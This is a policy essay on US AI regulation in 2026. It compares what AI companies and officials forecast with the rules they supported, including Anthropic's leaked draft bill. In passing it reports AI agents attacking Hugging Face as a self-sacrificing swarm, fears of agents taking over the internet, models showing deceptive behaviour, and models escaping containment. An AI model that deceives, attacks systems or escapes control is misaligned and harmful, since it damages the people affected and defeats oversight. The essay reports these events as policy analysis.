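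A legal trigger could avoid some of these problems. It would bind competitors at the same time, and someone other than the developer could take the measurement. But legislators can move thresholds too, and the EU has already postponed some of its AI rules.

Moving a threshold can be justified. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause if AI showed apparently deceptive behavior. Models have since shown such behavior, and the essay concludes that companies should pause. But a trigger chosen in 2020 might have been too sensitive. It is easier to tell whether a change in a threshold reflects learning or backsliding if whoever makes it must publish the evidence for it and is not the company that would benefit.

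### Capacity that officials refuse, misuse or build too late

Governments may also decline to prepare. The US government abandoned the Commerce Department's reporting rule before it took effect, after President Trump revoked the Biden order behind it. Winter and Bullock write that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much funding as CAISI receives, and that even this is far too little. Agencies can also lose their independence. One of Bullock's readers pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which could make it hard to keep expert staff.

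An agency and its funding would be harder to dismantle if they were set by statute rather than by executive order, but that would require Congress, which has been slow to act. People who want to wait because they expect the government to be better prepared later should therefore check whether it is preparing. If it is not, their argument for waiting gets weaker every year.

A capable government might also misuse its powers. Winter and Bullock say their measures are not "weighty substantive authorities that lend themselves to abuse", but Clark doubts this, since a determined government can turn a modest power into a forceful one. Winter and Bullock think the Department of War appears to have misused emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in contract negotiations. Because they fear such abuses, they leave a large expansion of emergency powers out of their plan.

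This is understandable, but their plan would help officials recognize a danger sooner without giving them much new power to stop it. If officials then had to ask Congress for that power, much of the lead time would still lie ahead. The Kill Switch Act would give the secretary some of that power, limited by consultation, reports to Congress and court review. Lieu wanted it passed by the end of 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

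On the shortest timelines, even a willing government may build capacity too late. Winter and Bullock assume that AI might arrive within ten years and that capacity takes years to build. If building it takes three years from December 2026, it will be ready at the end of 2029. That is early enough for someone whose median forecast is 2033, but more than a year after Amodei's forecast window ends.

Some preparation helps sooner. Agencies can hire a few experts within months, and the Kill Switch Act would require its first rules within 90 days of becoming law. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could order companies to slow down almost immediately, though preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. The executive branch can also act without a new law. In June 2026 it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill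 switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

But most of these fast measures are crude, and officials would use them before they had the expertise that radical optionality is supposed to provide. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 therefore has reason to reverse the usual order. They should want Congress to grant a limited standby power first, with an expiry date and a right of appeal, and officials to then build the expertise to use it well.

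## What forecasters and companies said, and what they did

It is easy to promise to accept binding rules once the evidence is strong enough. AI companies have been forecasting powerful AI, and advising lawmakers about it, since at least 2023, so their promises can now be compared with their conduct. The same four questions apply to each company and official:

- What did they forecast?
- Which rules did they oppose or want to postpone, and why?
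- What did they say would change their position?
- Did they change it when that happened?

### Anthropic before June 2026

Amodei did not explain Anthropic's early caution until June 2026, when he said that nobody had known what to require. This only partly matches what he said at the time. In July 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. He compared future models to cars and airplanes, and recommended that new models have to pass rigorous safety tests, including outside tests, before release. That is close to what he proposed three years later. But he also told the senators that the science of testing was in its infancy and needed money, which fits his later explanation.

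California's SB 1047 gave companies a specific bill to support or oppose. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop penalties for companies that had not yet caused any harm. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Amodei has since described having "mixed feelings" about the bill, which seems accurate, since Anthropic neither endorsed it nor opposed it to the end.

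In October 2024, about a month after Newsom's veto, Anthropic published *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, which said governments should act within 18 months because the time for preventing risks was running out. It asked for a law requiring developers to publish and follow safety policies. When the 18 months ended in April 2026, California had such a law in force, but Congress had not passed one. Setting a date counts in Anthropic's favor, because few people who argue for waiting give one. The company also asked for more regulation about six weeks after the deadline, although Amodei does not give the deadline as a reason.

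Anthropic's forecast and its policy differed most in June 2025, when Amodei wrote an op-ed opposing the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. He wrote that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years", as *In 10 years, all bets are off* reports. Instead of the ban, he asked Congress only for a federal standard requiring companies to disclose what they were doing. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he compared safety tests to wind tunnel trials for aircraft and noted that no federal law required the disclosures that leading companies were already making.

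In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei hoped that disclosure laws would show how serious the risks were, and thought that strong evidence of danger would justify equally strong rules. He expected these stronger laws to follow over the coming years. In a passage quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he also forecast that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its own successors without human help. If both had happened as he described, the laws might well have arrived after the AI systems they were meant to govern.

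### Anthropic's changes in 2026

Anthropic's position changed within about five months of that essay. The framework that Amodei released with his June essay would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Axios reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Anthropic did well on the fourth question, because it had said that strong evidence would change its position, judged that Claude Mythos Preview provided such evidence, and changed its position publicly.

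The June essay, though, gives two explanations for the earlier caution. One is the Collingridge dilemma, in that lawmakers could not yet have aimed stricter rules well. The other is that stricter rules seemed politically impossible. Amodei writes that disclosure laws, export controls and economic data "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." Someone who gives the first explanation thinks early substantive rules would have done more harm than good, while someone who gives the second may have wanted such rules but concluded that nobody would pass them. Amodei probably believed some of each, and his 2023 testimony suggests that the political explanation matters more than the essay's emphasis on Collingridge implies.

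In June, Amodei had warned against adopting measures stricter than testing before the evidence supported them, but by September he wanted companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

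This forecast leaves little time for legislation, since even California's SB 53 took almost a year. His plan therefore began with a step that needed no law, Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. The next steps were cooperation among companies in democracies, with government support where competition law was an obstacle, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

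At the end of November, Amodei proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and wider measures to control the pace of development. Anthropic also decided on its own to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait is consistent with his view that a company that slows down alone will fall behind, but it also means Anthropic was not yet accepting most of the burden of its own proposal.

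Amodei changed his recommendations within months each time the evidence changed, as a sincere advocate of waiting should. Waiting may still be a poor strategy on his timeline, because warning time could easily be shorter than lead time. He worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology, and a similar complaint applies to some of his own recommendations.

### The leaked draft bill

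On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. So the company had been privately showing lawmakers different rules from the ones it was asking for in public. The June column below draws on Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The October column comes mostly from Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

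| | June 2026 framework | October 2026 draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The government may block or deter a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent |
| Outside evaluators | They have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system keeps companies from picking the most lenient | The developer may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result |
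| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | The bill overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The imminent harm would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) also reported. Imminence is a strange requirement for a company with Anthropic's forecasts to propose. In September, Amodei worried about what a swarm of agents might do in 6 to 12 months. Under the draft, Commerce probably could not have acted on that worry until much of that time had passed.

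Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the Obernolte–Trahan bill, which its sponsors introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act. The journalist Shakeel Hashim made the fullest case in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). He points out that both bills require outside evaluators and override laws such as California's SB 53. But the FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

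The court procedure drew the angriest response. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider how the public might suffer if the model stayed available. The draft would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

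Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. His most relevant criticism is that the draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any improvement would need a new act of Congress. Yet Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. Anthropic's June framework had allowed for light rules at first, but expected policymakers to adapt them as models improved. The October draft kept the light rules without including a way to adapt them.

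Overriding state laws before effective federal rules exist makes this worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem in June about another blueprint for a federal framework. Congress can override state laws as soon as a bill passes, but it takes years to develop methods for measuring loss of control and to build up enough certified assessors. Until then, developers might face neither the old state duties nor effective federal ones, and if transformative AI arrives soon, that gap could cover the period that matters most.

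### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him at length. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legislative language and that a few congressional offices had seen it. The draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new. He conceded that the preemption language needed to change so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

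Cimino wanted courts to act quickly on blocking orders in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace dangers, while guarding against abuse. Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse, because the government had restricted its models that summer. Its June proposals had asked for protection against political favoritism. But court review can protect companies from a vindictive official without requiring the danger to be imminent or requiring the judge to weigh only the harm that a blocking order would do.

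Mowshowitz also objects to the comparison with workplace safety, because an AI disaster, unlike an ordinary workplace hazard, might be permanent. Even workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without notice to the employer. He would have the government take a model down before arguing about it. He thinks this already happens without proper rules, as it did with Fable 5.

Cimino defended the threshold by saying the company had copied it from California. The numbers are the same, but California uses them to define which disasters a company must plan for, long before any of them is close. The draft would use them to decide when the government may intervene. A high threshold does much more harm when used for that purpose, because it delays the last safeguard.

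On December 7, Amodei said that his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and that the document's language on preemption was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He had not read the text, and he said Anthropic's position had not changed. He also planned to take part in lobbying personally. His account is compatible with Cimino's, but Cimino had presented the draft as a faithful, if imperfect, version of the company's policy, while Amodei presented it as something nobody had asked the team to write in that form.

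Not having read a draft bill is a weak defense for a large company's chief executive, even if it is believable, because lawmakers respond to the text they are given and may treat a company's first offer as the most they can get. The November essay took the opposite position on state laws. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's statement that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further in most areas. That position is stronger than the June framework. Nobody outside Anthropic can know whether the company would have adopted it if Politico had not published the draft.

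Anthropic therefore passes the test on its public statements but does much worse on its private lobbying. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that its new proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### OpenAI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. Days later, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI might surpass experts in most fields within ten years, and that superintelligence would probably need an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

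His timelines then shortened. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that October he set March 2028 as the company's target for a fully automated AI researcher. His support for licensing weakened over the same period. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because it thought the federal government should set policy on frontier AI. In March 2025, its federal policy proposal to the White House was a voluntary partnership that would shield companies from state laws. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership.

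Altman could have had reasons for this that are consistent with expecting AGI soon. He had proposed licenses only for very capable systems, and in 2025 he could have thought that existing models were still below that level. He could also have decided that Chinese competition had become more dangerous than careless development at home. In the first case, he should have kept supporting a license for the systems he expected to build by 2028. In the second, he should have said what would make approval acceptable again. He did neither. OpenAI therefore does badly on the third question, because it stated no condition that anyone could check it against.

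OpenAI's position shifted again in 2026. Altman responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, as Karpf notes, a few weeks after OpenAI's own agents had shown what could go wrong. He may have changed his mind in response to that evidence. His response also required little of OpenAI, since he agreed that companies should slow down together and had not returned to his 2023 proposal that an agency should decide who may build the most capable systems.

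### Meta and Leading the Future

In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably decide what path the technology took. Meta's spending was consistent with this view, and he later said he would rather risk misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late.

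The same month, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. In August and September the company set up political committees to support state candidates who favored light regulation of AI, and by early 2026 the press was reporting that it planned to spend $65 million. Meta also spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though that total wasn't limited to AI.

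In his letter, Zuckerberg acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and he promised to be careful about which models Meta made freely available. His view seems to be that precautions are necessary and that Meta should choose them, and he named no evidence that would lead him to accept a binding rule. This view isn't contradictory. But he forecast that the decisive period would end around 2030, so opposing state rules without proposing a federal alternative for the years before then comes close to opposing any rules while they could still matter.

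Leading the Future is harder to judge because it is a political committee with many donors and no forecast of its own. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman. It says it wants one national framework for AI in place of many state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Some of its donors probably expect AI to be an ordinary, very profitable technology, so there is no tension between what they expect and the policy they support.

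Brockman's case is different because he had signed the 2023 statement about superintelligence within ten years. He could reply that a national framework might be strict, and that New York's bill was still in its tougher version when the committee targeted Bores in late 2025. He would need to show that the committee works as hard for a strong federal law as it does against state laws.

Anthropic has also spent money on elections, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The spending on both sides shows how much each wants its preferred rules, but it isn't evidence about whether those rules are good.

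### Sacks and the Trump administration

David Sacks does not seem to share the forecast of AI leaders who expect superintelligence and resist regulation, though he is often grouped with them. In August 2025 he wrote that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong, since leading models were clustering at similar levels and no company's AI had improved itself far beyond the rest. Someone with that view can consistently oppose a federal AI regulator, even if he is mistaken about the technology. The acceleration that Amodei and others reported in 2026 is evidence against Sacks's view, and he should say whether it has changed his mind.

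The administration as a whole has described AI's effects in much grander terms. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks co-signed, promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once." That meets the definition of transformative AI, but the plan gave no date. It treated the size of the change mainly as a reason to win the AI race and did not say what evidence would justify binding safety rules.

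The administration's conduct has changed anyway. Besides the voluntary reviews and the restrictions on particular models in the summer of 2026, the White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that, according to Amodei, advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These steps seem inconsistent with the president's claim in September that the danger was a hoax. The simplest explanation may be that officials disagree. The administration has responded to evidence of danger while continuing to resist binding law, and it has never said what would change its position.

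### Why the record cannot establish motive

In these cases, only Anthropic said in advance what would change its position and then changed it. That is evidence of consistency, but much weaker evidence of sincerity, because the events that gave companies new evidence also changed the politics and the companies' commercial position. The table lists three changes and how each explanation would account for them.

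| Change | New evidence | Political opportunity | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman turns against prior approval, 2023–2025 | Chinese developers were catching up | The new administration disliked regulation | OpenAI had more products to delay |
| Anthropic asks for testing and blocking powers, June 2026 | Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws | The White House had begun to review models, and the public was turning against unregulated AI | A leading company can afford tests that challengers cannot |
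| Altman welcomes a slowdown, September 2026 | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | AI company employees were asking for one | OpenAI was losing ground and could use a break |

The difficulty is that every cell is plausible. Commercial interest, especially, could explain any company's request for any policy, so it is little help in understanding a particular company. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race, and was about to sell shares to the public, when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader might want a slowdown to protect its position, but a company that is behind might want one to catch up.

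Even apparent sacrifices, such as delaying the training of a new model by six weeks, are hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced his plan, according to Parekh. Investors may have thought that the delay was too short to matter, that the proposed law would hurt competitors more, or that a careful company was a safer investment. The price may also have risen for unrelated reasons.

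The explanations can be distinguished when the evidence and the politics favor different positions. In June 2025 the House had just passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the White House disliked AI regulation. Amodei's public opposition to the ban is hard to explain as political opportunism, although his alternative would have required little new from Anthropic, which already made most of the disclosures he proposed. By October the evidence of danger was stronger and regulation had become more politically feasible, yet the company's draft was weaker than its June proposals. Neither the evidence nor political opportunism explains that change. A wish to protect itself from regulators would explain it, and so would a badly supervised drafting process, which is Amodei's explanation.

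Companies that say they want strong federal rules will face a better test after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), though the president can still veto a bill. The companies will have to tell the new Congress exactly which rules they want, at a time when their answers could become law. If the text Anthropic offers then matches the November essay, including the parts that would burden it most, the October draft will look more like the mistake Amodei says it was.
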